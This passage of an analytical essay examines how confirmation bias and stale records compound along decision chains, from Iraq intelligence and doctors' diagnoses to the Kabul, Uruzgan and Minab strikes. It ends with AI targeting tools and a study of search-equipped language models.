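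Analysts probably believed Curveball because of their assumptions about Iraq. Double counting is a better explanation of why people further along the chain did not realise how much depended on him. Both inquiries looked for political pressure and found no evidence that it had shaped the estimate. The Commission mainly blamed the analysts' assumptions about Iraq, which had used chemical weapons in the past and had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before 1991. Those assumptions could account for most of the analysts' confidence. Someone who started at 70 percent and gave Curveball a likelihood ratio of 4 would reach 90 percent without counting anything twice. But 4 is high for a source whom no US service had vetted, and the agencies had not written "has" until his reports arrived.

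### Telling agreement from repetition

Agreement between stages is often real evidence, so discounting all of it would also be a mistake. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, critics faulted the US agencies for failing to put together what each knew. According to Hastie, teams can gather more information than individuals, and their members' errors tend to offset each other. If four sensors with unrelated faults had each flagged the warehouse, 97 percent would be the right answer.

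To tell the difference, the commander has to ask how likely each person was to agree if the claim were false, given what that person had already heard. Suppose a more careful analyst also writes up 90 percent of the flags over real explosives but only 40 percent of the false alarms. That analyst's note has a ratio of 2.25 and raises the probability from 31 percent to 50. The two analysts might write identical notes, so the commander would need to know how often each rejects a flag and how often those rejections are correct.

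Even a report with a separate origin may add little. If fertiliser set off one sensor, it will probably set off a second sensor of the same type.

People can also agree for conflicting reasons. Most US agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The CIA based this judgement on aluminium tubes that it thought were for enriching uranium, and would not have reached it without them. The Department of Energy, which had more expertise, thought the tubes were for something else but considered other purchases sufficient evidence that the programme was being rebuilt. The CIA did not think those purchases were enough, so the two agencies' agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. The Silberman-Robb Commission objected that the phrase "most agencies believe" hid this disagreement.

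Plain repetition can help if the commander doubts that the sensor flagged the building at all, because a second person who saw the flag can reassure him that it did. But no number of such people should raise his estimate above 31 percent, the estimate he would have if he had seen the flag himself.

It would help if people passed on their evidence along with their conclusions. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, a crowd eventually corrects itself if people can see the evidence behind earlier choices as well as the choices, because the evidence accumulates. Before the Iraq war, readers of CIA reports usually could not tell whether a series of reports came from one source or several. An AI tool that summarises such a series may not be able to tell either, since language models can also mistake repeats for separate evidence.

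Disagreement deserves more weight than agreement when it comes from someone who usually agrees. Hastie cites a theoretical analysis by Calvert (1985) in which colleagues biased towards one's own view are often the more reliable source of contrary information. In the warehouse case, for example, the first analyst approves most flags, so an approval multiplies the odds that a find is real by only 1.2. But the analyst rejects 25 percent of false alarms and 10 percent of real finds, so a rejection divides those odds by 2.5.

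## How a favoured hypothesis shapes the search for evidence

Double counting makes old evidence look new, but a confirmation cascade can also grow as new evidence comes in. Suppose the commander in the warehouse case puts off the raid and has a drone watch the building for a night. The drone's crew know that someone suspects explosives. They will probably watch this warehouse and not the one next door, which limits what they can find out. If two men load heavy sacks into a van, the crew may think they are seeing bomb-makers at work, although fertiliser would look the same from the air. If a farmer drives up at dawn and pays for a sack, the crew may recognise that this suggests the warehouse sells fertiliser but give it little weight.

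A favoured hypothesis can therefore change what people look for, how they read ambiguous evidence, and how much they discount evidence that doesn't fit. Correcting one of these effects leaves the others in place. A crew that reads every image fairly can still go wrong if it has pointed the camera at only one building. (Rabin and Schrag's model, in which people misread some of the signals against their hypothesis, covers only the misreading.)

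The effect on the search is the easiest to miss, because every observation may be accurate. Suppose that any half hour at a harmless warehouse has a 10 percent chance of producing something that looks suspicious, such as a van with covered windows. A crew that watches for eight hours has an 81 percent chance of seeing at least one such thing. Unless the crew members know how often such things happen at other warehouses, they can't tell that the sighting is very weak evidence.

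### Mindsets and weights

The best-known account of how a favoured hypothesis affects analysts is *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) by Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA. Heuer used "mindset" for the assumptions and expectations through which an analyst takes in new information. He thought analysts needed one to make sense of the amount of material they receive. But mindsets form quickly and resist change, because people fit new information into the picture they already have.

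Heuer drew on an experiment in which people watched a blurred photograph come slowly into focus. Those who started with a very blurred picture needed a sharper image to recognise it than those who started with a less blurred one, because their early guesses interfered with recognition. Analysts often start on a question when the information is at its poorest. The rest then reaches them in small pieces, each easy to fit to their existing view. Heuer thought that a newcomer who saw all the evidence at once might judge it better.

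More information doesn't necessarily help, either. Heuer also described a study of experienced racing handicappers, who predicted races using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts about each horse. On average their predictions were no better with 40 facts than with 5, but the handicappers became steadily more confident.

An experiment at MITRE, a US research organisation, tried to distinguish misreading evidence from giving it too little weight. For *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes and colleagues asked professionals, some of them experienced intelligence analysts, to work out what caused a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. People who favoured different explanations mostly agreed about which explanation a piece of evidence supported, but they gave more weight to the evidence for their own. Experienced analysts showed the bias too. If this holds more widely, asking colleagues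 whether an item counts for or against a hypothesis may not expose the bias, because they will give the same answer. The finding may not apply to evidence such as a grainy video, which is easier to misread than the written statements used at MITRE.

### Confident doctors

*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* reports three online experiments with family doctors in England that tested whether a list of possible diagnoses makes doctors less sure of their first idea. The list had no clear and consistent effect. The doctors' initial certainty mattered much more.

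In the second experiment, 248 doctors each read short descriptions of two patients, one with chest pain and one with constipation. For each patient, they gave a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. They could then ask for up to seven more facts, such as the patient's family history. The researchers had chosen these facts because they did not point to any particular diagnosis. After each fact, the doctors rated how strongly it supported their diagnosis.

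For each extra point of certainty, doctors asked for about 8 percent fewer facts, rated those facts about half a point more supportive on a ten-point scale, and had about a third lower odds of changing the diagnosis. They also listed slightly fewer alternatives. The same pattern appeared in the third experiment, with 190 other doctors. In the first experiment, with 194 doctors, more certain doctors were again less likely to change their minds, even though the later facts could suggest a different disease.

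Some of this is reasonable, since a doctor who is nearly sure has less to gain from another question and should need more evidence before changing the diagnosis. The ratings are harder to defend, because the likelihood ratio of a fact doesn't depend on how sure anyone was beforehand. Two doctors with the same diagnosis should therefore agree on how strongly a normal test result supports it.

However, the researchers did not assign certainty at random, so the more certain doctors may have known more about the disease. The facts were also less neutral than intended. In the constipation case, doctors rated them at 7.3 out of 10 on average when the description suggested irritable bowel syndrome and at 3.2 when it suggested bowel cancer. One fact was that the patient had no blood in the stool, which does count somewhat against cancer. The analysis adjusted for whether the first diagnosis was serious,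 so this does not explain away the link between certainty and ratings, but it means that a high rating was not always biased.

The results for the lists are a warning for designers of decision aids. In the second experiment, doctors who had seen a list of twelve possible diagnoses rated the new facts as slightly more supportive of their first idea. The researchers suspected that doctors were reassured by finding their own diagnosis on the list, so they removed the most likely diagnosis from the list for the third experiment.

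| List shown to the doctor | Doctors who changed their diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No list | 18.0% |
| List that included the most likely diagnosis | 9.4% |
| List without the most likely diagnosis | 18.9% |

These figures cover only doctors whose first diagnosis was the most likely one. They are consistent with the idea of reassurance but don't establish it. The list in the second experiment always came with the second patient, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the results. Removing the obvious diagnosis from the list did no better than showing no list.

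Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers found that early lists made doctors more accurate. Those doctors worked through longer and more realistic cases, and in one study they interviewed actors playing patients. Without a list, their interview notes dealt mostly with the diagnosis they ended up giving, but with one they also recorded observations relevant to other diseases. This is some of the more direct evidence that a favoured hypothesis narrows the search, although the doctors may have asked about things they didn't write down.

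### Eight hours in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US forces were evacuating people from there and expected another attack. They had withdrawn inside the airport, so they had nobody in the city who could check a suspicious house.

General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, described the following days at a briefing (transcript in U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his officers received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of it conflicting. One recurring report was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. Other intelligence pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners seemed to be using. On the morning of 29 August, as many as six Reaper drones were watching the compound.

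| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:52 | A white Corolla arrives at the compound. Two men get out, meet a third and take a bag from him |
| 9:05 | The car picks up another man, who is carrying a bag |
| 9:35 | The three men reach a building that contains the office of an aid organisation, and go in |
| 11:19 | They unload bags and jugs from the car, and leave three minutes later |
| 12:11 | The car stops at an office building for over an hour |
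| 2:00 | It returns to the aid organisation's building, where men later load the boot |
| 3:47 | The car leaves with four men in it |
| 4:11 to 4:39 | It drops off three of them, one at a time |
| 4:51 | It backs into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport |
| 4:53 | A Hellfire missile hits it |

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for the aid organisation, Nutrition and Education International.

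Following the car was sensible, given the intelligence. But its make was weak evidence, because the Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan and often turns up in threat reports, as Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out. The strike cell, the team in Qatar running the operation, then gave this car more attention than any other. McKenzie said his forces tracked many other people that day, but focused on this car because they had limited resources and thought it was a good lead. They therefore had no comparable record of what an innocent driver in Kabul did over the same eight hours.

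The strike cell interpreted what it saw in light of the threat. Ahmadi was handed a computer bag, and the airport bomber had used one three days earlier. According to Just Security, the man who gave him the bag was his boss. The strike cell took the containers in the boot for explosives, but they held water, which Ahmadi was taking home because his supply there was unreliable. The Dallas Express reports that Central Command's own papers mention frequent stops, an erratic route and packages that men had "gingerly loaded". The word "gingerly" includes an interpretation, so someone who read it without seeing the video would get the suspicion as part of the description.

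The strike cell's best piece of evidence came at around 11:20. As the men were unloading the car, US forces received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. The two must have seemed to match, but in a city of several million people, many others would have been unloading cars at that hour. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that the military never tracked the Corolla that the intelligence had warned about.

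An analyst can become very confident by treating each of a day's errands as weak evidence for the same hypothesis. If the analyst thinks the bag, the jugs, the route, the careful loading and the final stop are each twice as likely from a bomber as from an aid worker, the analyst will multiply the odds that the person is a bomber by 32. If all five are about as likely from either, the odds should hardly change.

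The car's last stop was Ahmadi's home. A man walked up to it, and the strike cell judged him to be a co-conspirator. He was Ahmadi's cousin, a former contractor for the US military. Just Security's account suggests that the cell suspected him only because he was with Ahmadi, whom it had already misidentified. The cell believed the area was clear of civilians and fired while the car was stationary, partly to reduce the risk to bystanders. The missile killed three men and seven children. CIVIC (2021), a group that works to protect civilians in war, names a two-year-old among the dead.

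Video from two minutes before the launch shows at least one child in the compound, but nobody in the strike cell noticed. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who investigated the strike. He told reporters that the child was not "100 percent obvious" even to people reviewing the footage afterwards, and that to notice a child "you have to be no kidding looking for it". He meant this as a defence, but it also describes what went wrong with the search, because the cell had spent the day looking for signs of a bomb. Said later stated that two children were visible nine seconds before the launch, according to Just Security.

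Even the explosion seemed to confirm the hypothesis, because the fireball was larger than a Hellfire should produce. Officials announced that the car had contained explosives. Later analysis found that the missile had most likely ignited a propane tank behind the car.

### A unique strike or a faulty method

Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 directly involved in the strike. The full report is classified. The public summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), blames "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and finds no violation of the law of war. It says those involved believed they were preventing an imminent attack. Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias (including a "red team" to argue the other side), better sharing of information during a strike, and a review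 of how crews check for civilians.

He says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* that the intelligence itself was probably sound, and that the main mistake was connecting it to "that house and that car". McKenzie had defended the choice of compound by telling reporters that ISIS-K launched rockets from it the next day, although later in the same briefing he said "near" it. Both men could be right if the attackers were using a different building nearby. In that case the seed hypothesis was wrong before the Corolla arrived, and eight hours of watching the car could not have revealed the error unless someone had rechecked whether this was the right house.

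Said warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, and his recommendations apply only to urgent, defensive strikes in cities. He called this strike "very unique" because the strike cell was acting in self-defence with little time. In an ordinary counterterrorism strike, analysts watch a target for days or longer to learn its "pattern of life", meaning its normal routine. Here they followed the car for eight hours, which is not long enough to learn what its driver does on a normal day. McKenzie was less clear about time, saying both that the strike was "not a rushed strike" and that his forces were under "extreme time pressure".

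Critics replied that the method was at fault. A former official who had defended the professionalism of drone crews asked in Just Security why the military had no system for catching confirmation bias after twenty years of such strikes. The writer also found it remarkable that the strike cell did not know one of the buildings was the office of an American aid group. In 2015, a US aircrew had killed more than forty people in an attack on a hospital in Afghanistan after a similar failure to use a list of protected sites. In an interview carried by SDPB (2022), the journalist Azmat Khan, who has investigated air strikes in three countries, argued that Kabul was "not one mistake" and pointed to the failure to re-evaluate the target. The Intercept (2021) described the evidence behind such strikes as often "razor thin".

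The critics have the stronger argument about the list of aid offices. Lack of time may explain why nobody built up a pattern of life, but it doesn't explain why the list was missing or unused, since someone could have prepared one years earlier. Neither side has published much that shows whether most strikes rest on evidence this weak. Journalists investigate strikes that seem to have gone wrong, and the military keeps most of its files secret.

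Confirmation bias is also an easy conclusion to reach after the fact. If Ahmadi had been a bomber, the same eight hours would probably have looked like patient cross-checking. A fairer test is what the strike cell did to find out whether it was wrong. Identifying the building where the car made its two longest stops would have been a useful step. Said reported that no one involved had raised a concern, according to Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report*, which also criticises the choice of an Air Force general to investigate a drone strike. That silence could mean either that the evidence looked convincing or that nobody had the job of doubting it.

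JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) reports that the newspaper sued for Central Command's investigation and obtained 66 partly redacted pages. Six of nine witnesses said they had learned soon after the strike that civilians might have been hit, one of them after about twenty minutes. Within three hours, analysts believed three children were dead, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Yet on 1 September General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous" and said it had killed an ISIS facilitator. Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents the family, said military personnel "saw what they wanted to see". That goes a little beyond the evidence, because they may have seen what they expected to see. After the airport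 bombing, they had reason to expect an attack.

### Reports of children in Uruzgan

The strike cell missed the children in Kabul. In an earlier US strike in Afghanistan, analysts did report children, but other people played the reports down.

On 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan troops were operating in the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province. Intercepted messages described insurgents gathering to attack the troops. Three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians were travelling through the hills some miles away. US helicopters destroyed the convoy, killing up to 23 people and wounding 12.

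*Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) lists the groups that had been watching: a Predator drone crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 aircraft and the special forces unit on the ground. The analysts, known as screeners, studied the drone's video and sent their findings to the drone crew. The drone crew passed information to an air controller with the special forces, who passed it to the ground commander. The commander could not see the vehicles, so he depended on this chain for information.

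When the screeners reported children, the drone's pilot passed this on as "possible children". The sensor operator, who controlled the camera, said, "I really doubt that children call." The controller acknowledged the pilot's message and repeated the commander's plan to keep tracking the vehicles until helicopters were ready and then "take out the whole lot of them". The geographer Derek Gregory describes the exchange in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, drawing on the Army's investigation file.

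The pilot later told the investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, that his crew would say "possible" when they were not sure of something a screener reported. That rule is reasonable if a crew applies it to everything. In the vasculitis case, by contrast, "possible" disappeared as the diagnosis moved from one doctor to the next. Adding a qualifier to a claim against the favoured hypothesis has the same effect as removing one from a claim that fits it.

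By the end of the chain, the children were no longer mentioned. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), McHale found that two had been seen near the vehicles, but that the drone crew led the commander to believe there were only armed insurgents. The helicopter crews arrived late and heard only a summary. According to an account reproduced in Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), they were told of 21 "military-age males" and at least three positively identified weapons. Dead Wild Roses is a blog and not a strong source, but this agrees with McHale's finding about the commander. The phrase "positively identified" suggests that reports of weapons were treated with less caution than reports of children.

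The convoy's route did not count against the hypothesis either. At one point the vehicles headed away from the US troops. In the blog's account, the commander took this as a sign that the enemy was manoeuvring and that an important insurgent was on board. The official summary of McHale's report, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), likewise says that he thought the insurgents were trying to outflank him. Insurgents do sometimes circle round a position. But if he would have taken driving towards the troops as an attack, and took driving away as an outflanking manoeuvre, he could not use the direction of travel to judge whether these were insurgents at all.

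McHale concluded that the drone crew "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also faulted two command posts for failing to analyse the situation properly. The commanding general in Afghanistan reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

The Uruzgan strike makes it harder to blame the Kabul strike mainly on time pressure. The drone crew in Uruzgan followed the convoy for three and a half hours, and McHale credited the ground commander with "tactical patience" for letting the situation develop. But McHale wrote that the time gained "was wasted" by inaccurate reporting and poor analysis. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to look for evidence against the hypothesis and that evidence reaches the decision-maker.

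Extra people may not help much either. As the situation grew more serious, the unit in Florida doubled the staff in every position to get "more eyes on the mission". They were all watching the same video, which had a narrow field of view, so their agreement about a blurred figure would have been much weaker evidence than footage from a second camera or a report from someone on the ground.

The two strikes differed in many ways. One took place in a capital city during an evacuation and the other in the countryside during a raid, and the Uruzgan commander had intercepted messages about a real enemy nearby. But in both, people at a distance watched civilians on video for hours with an attack already in mind, and they stayed confident until after the first missile. In Uruzgan, the helicopter crew, who had not followed the convoy through the night, were the ones who stopped firing, when they saw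 brightly coloured clothing that suggested there were women and children among the passengers.

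## How corrections fail to reach the people who act

In Uruzgan, the screeners' reports of children entered the chain and other people then weakened them, but some corrections never enter it. Suppose the analyst in the warehouse case learns the next morning that the building stores fertiliser, and rewrites the note. The AI tool has already summarised the first version, and the briefing officer is working from that summary. Unless the analyst finds out who has the summary and tells them about the change, the officer will still brief the commander about explosives.

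On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The building had once been part of a military base, and US military records still listed it as one. An American analyst had noticed the change about seven years earlier.

### From base to school

The base belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Guard Corps' navy still used the buildings next to the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, describes how the site changed between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. The site also gained a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls decorated in blue and pink. The school had also had an online presence for years.

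The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with data on foreign sites, continued to label the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that label, without checking it against recent images, to produce coordinates for the strike. The missiles hit during morning lessons. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 structures in the Guard compound, so the missiles seem to have landed where they were aimed.

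Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 182, including about 120 to 168 children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission put the toll at 157, including 123 children. The highest figures, 168 children and 14 teachers, come from Iranian state media, as quoted in CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

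Within two weeks, a preliminary military assessment found the United States at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its full investigation, so most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

### The note from 2019

In 2019 an analyst saw that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the observation never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes this account to the Los Angeles Times. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, attributes the same account to Bloomberg. The two reports may not be independent, since The Decoder's summary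 of the Los Angeles Times story describes Bloomberg asking the DIA for comment.

The label was in the database that officers use to develop targets, so it would turn up whenever they looked up the site, without anyone having to decide to pass it on. The correction was in a separate tool, and would have gone further only if someone had thought to send it on. To pass on a correction, a person has to realise that others are still relying on the old version, find out who they are and get someone to change the record.

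The Decoder reports that the building went through several reviews, but nobody updated the database afterwards. It also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If that is right, the pictures dated from about 2019 and should have shown a school. According to Erfan, a satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Old pictures would then be only part of the explanation. Perhaps nobody looked closely, or perhaps people who expected a base mistook the playground for part of it.

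The database, known as MIDB, also made corrections laborious. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. During the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

Iran's navy had been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026). When President Trump made the navy one of the main targets of the war, officers needed records that probably few people had been maintaining.

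### Warnings about old intelligence

A label's age is a reason to doubt it, though an old label may still be right. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one military building in a hundred passes to civilian use each year. Even if every label was right when entered, after ten years a list of 1,000 targets labeled as military buildings would include about 96 civilian ones, and their entries would look just like the others.

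Cohen's July CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior officers bypassed warnings in critical databases that information about potential targets was severely out of date. They then approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the officers did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. According to Common Dreams, officers saw messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". All three articles draw on CNN's reporting from a few unnamed people, so together they provide only one account.

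If the account is accurate, the warnings were about how old the intelligence was. Nobody is reported to have told the commanders that this building was a school. The difference may matter legally. According to a Just Security article published before CNN's report, commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible under international law unless someone had specifically warned them that the label was wrong.

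A warning that applies to a large part of a list doesn't identify which entries are wrong, which helps explain why the warnings were easy to bypass. The officer has to recheck every entry the warning covers or go ahead, and The New Arab reports that analysts could not update everything before the strikes began.

Lack of time is a weaker excuse here than in the Kabul strike, where the strike cell believed an attack was imminent. The school was a fixed site, it had been separate from the base for about ten years, and the United States helped choose the day the war began. Rechecking need not have taken long. Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. If each check took an hour, fifty analysts could check a thousand targets in three working days.

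### Checks that others were supposed to make

Several people, and one piece of software, were in a position to catch the error.

| Possible check | What reportedly happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the building | Nobody updated the database afterwards | The Decoder |
| Targeting officers at Central Command | They used the DIA's data without checking that it was current | Just Security |
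| Military lawyers | A review based on the DIA's label would not have exposed the error | Just Security |
| Optional vetting of the intelligence | It is unclear whether anyone asked for it | The Decoder |
| Computer comparison of satellite images | It is unclear whether anyone asked for it | Albergotti |
| Civilian-harm specialists | None looked at the site | Erfan |
| Maven | It did not flag the record | Erfan |

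Checking the DIA's label against the DIA's own data can't reveal an error in that data. A lawyer who is told that a target is a naval base will assess whether a naval base is a lawful target, even if the site is actually a school. The law of war requires attackers to presume that a school is civilian in cases of doubt, but this rule doesn't help when an officer reads a firm label, sees no school, and so has no doubt.

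The image comparison software looks for changes between older and newer pictures, so it could have revealed the new walls. By Albergotti's account, however, human reviewers would normally ask for a comparison only after noticing something odd, and a reviewer with an old label and an old picture would probably notice nothing.

Vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, might also have worked. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. The official apparently did not know whether vetting had happened and assumed that it must have. People inside the chain can easily make the same assumption.

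Even a good check becomes much weaker when people assume someone else is making it. Suppose three reviewers work separately, and each catches 80 percent of wrong labels when they look at a new satellite picture. If all three always look, together they will miss fewer than one wrong label in a hundred. If each trusts the others and looks only a quarter of the time, together they will miss about half. One reviewer who knew nobody else was looking, and so always looked, would miss only 20 percent.

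There were also fewer people to make the checks. Erfan cites Bloomberg's finding that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90 percent, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. He also thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Both points seem fair. A staff shortage explains a missed check, but the commanders who went ahead knew about it.

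### What Maven is said to have done

In the first weeks, many critics suspected AI. The New York Times reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs had caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, told him in March that people were to blame. They said the military would have selected a fixed site like the Guard compound in advance, probably from a list compiled over decades. Albergotti argued that AI probably would not have made this error, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

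By September, reports on the unreleased Pentagon inquiry gave software a larger role. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the inquiry, listed over-reliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. The headline of Erfan's summary goes further and has the Pentagon blaming AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a more careful summary. The military's records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes.

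Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since the company may never have promised such a check, while officers assumed that a system connected to so many sources would make one. If Maven did not check for old data, the absence of a warning was no evidence of whether the data was current. Taking it as reassurance would be a form of automation bias that better recommendations would not fix.

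After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions, including one to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". This addition is better evidence that the check was technically possible than that Palantir had been responsible for making it, though Erfan treats it almost as an admission.

The accounts from March and September are compatible. People let the label go out of date, software put it on a list of recommendations, and other people trusted the list. Just Security had suggested early on that an AI system could have given the error a "false aura of analytical confidence" even if it hadn't created the error. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, which fits both accounts.

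The evidence about Maven is thin. It comes from unnamed people who spoke to one news organisation, and it is unclear from the summaries how many officers expected a warning or whether any of them handled this target. "Recommended" could also mean little more than that Maven listed a site the database already classed as military. Reports differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model used with Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reports that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Neither report connects Claude to the choice of the school.

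Speed may have mattered more than any single recommendation. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the systems' main purpose was to generate as many potential targets as possible. Such a tool speeds up the use of every label in the database, right or wrong, but a person still has to notice an error and report it before it can be corrected.

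### After the strike

Trump at first blamed Iran for the attack. Lowell reports in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that the claim came from an early US assessment that the missile was Iranian, and that officials dismissed the assessment almost immediately. Here too the first report spread further than its correction, although a president may have other reasons to repeat a convenient claim.

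The lessons of the strike were also slow to reach people who could use them. Cohen reports that Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have learned from them. By early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage and was taking time because the failures went back years and involved several layers.

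Another CNN source thought leaders were trying to limit the damage. In 2025 the DIA had assessed that US strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contradicting Trump, and the agency's director later lost his job. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. But if analysts believe an unwelcome correction can end a career, some will keep their corrections to themselves.

In May, the head of Central Command described the investigation as "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In late October, EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon had still not announced a release date.

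### A neglected record or a confirmation cascade

Unlike the first ideas about Curveball's trailers and the white Corolla, which were probably wrong from the start, the seed hypothesis in Minab, that the building was part of a base, was true when someone first recorded it.

The strike is arguably still a confirmation cascade. The label gained authority as it moved from a database entry to a set of coordinates, a recommendation and an approved target, without anyone adding evidence about the building. Senator Kaine objected in a letter to the school's presence on "the lists of verified targets" (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). If the military itself used the word "verified", the label had become stronger, much as a diagnosis does when someone drops the word "possible".

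But nobody has published evidence that anyone grew more confident about this building, or even considered it individually. The strike cell in Kabul studied one car for eight hours, whereas the school may have been processed as one entry among a thousand. The strike can also be explained without a cascade. If the only person between the DIA and the missile had been a careful officer who counted the record once, that officer would probably still have approved the target, because one official record is normally a good reason to believe that a building is military.

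Neglect of an old record therefore describes the cause better. The later stages did harm mainly because they looked like checks, which gave everyone a reason not to look at the building again.

Double counting and stale records need different remedies. To prevent double counting, people need to trace each claim back to its source. In Minab that would have led them to one DIA record, and would have helped only if they had also seen its date and treated it as a reason to look again. To prevent stale records, someone must be responsible for renewing them, and a correction entered in any system should at least suspend the label in all the others. The military could also take a target off the list once its record reaches a certain age, until someone confirms it. In the invented example, this would protect 96 civilian buildings but also hold back 904 genuine military targets. The delay matters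 less for fixed sites, which will still be there after someone has checked them.

Central Command has moved partly in this direction. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Officers also have more public information and stronger procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. With these changes, someone might well have noticed a school with painted walls and an online presence. But Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. When it flags a wrong label, a person has to act on the flag and then change the record, or the next list will contain the same mistake.

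## How AI models take up a hypothesis and pass it on

The database behind the Minab strike could only return the wrong label it held. A language model given a wrong label can also look for evidence about it, and may then find the mistake or write a persuasive page supporting the label. If the briefing officer in the warehouse case tells the AI tool that the building is probably an explosives store and asks it to check, the value of the answer depends on what the tool searches for, what it opens and how it uses what it finds. Researchers can log each step, which is hard to do with a human analyst.

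### A wrong name planted before the search

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models using 1,000 small fictional worlds. Each world had 19 to 29 documents of a sentence or two about invented people and events, so that no model could answer from memory. In 200 of these worlds, the model had to answer a question such as "Who was the author of this book?" Three documents supported the right author and three a wrong one. The right name came from firsthand records of the time and the wrong name from later records, so a careful reader could tell which was right. The model had eight actions in all, which it could use to run keyword searches or open documents in full.

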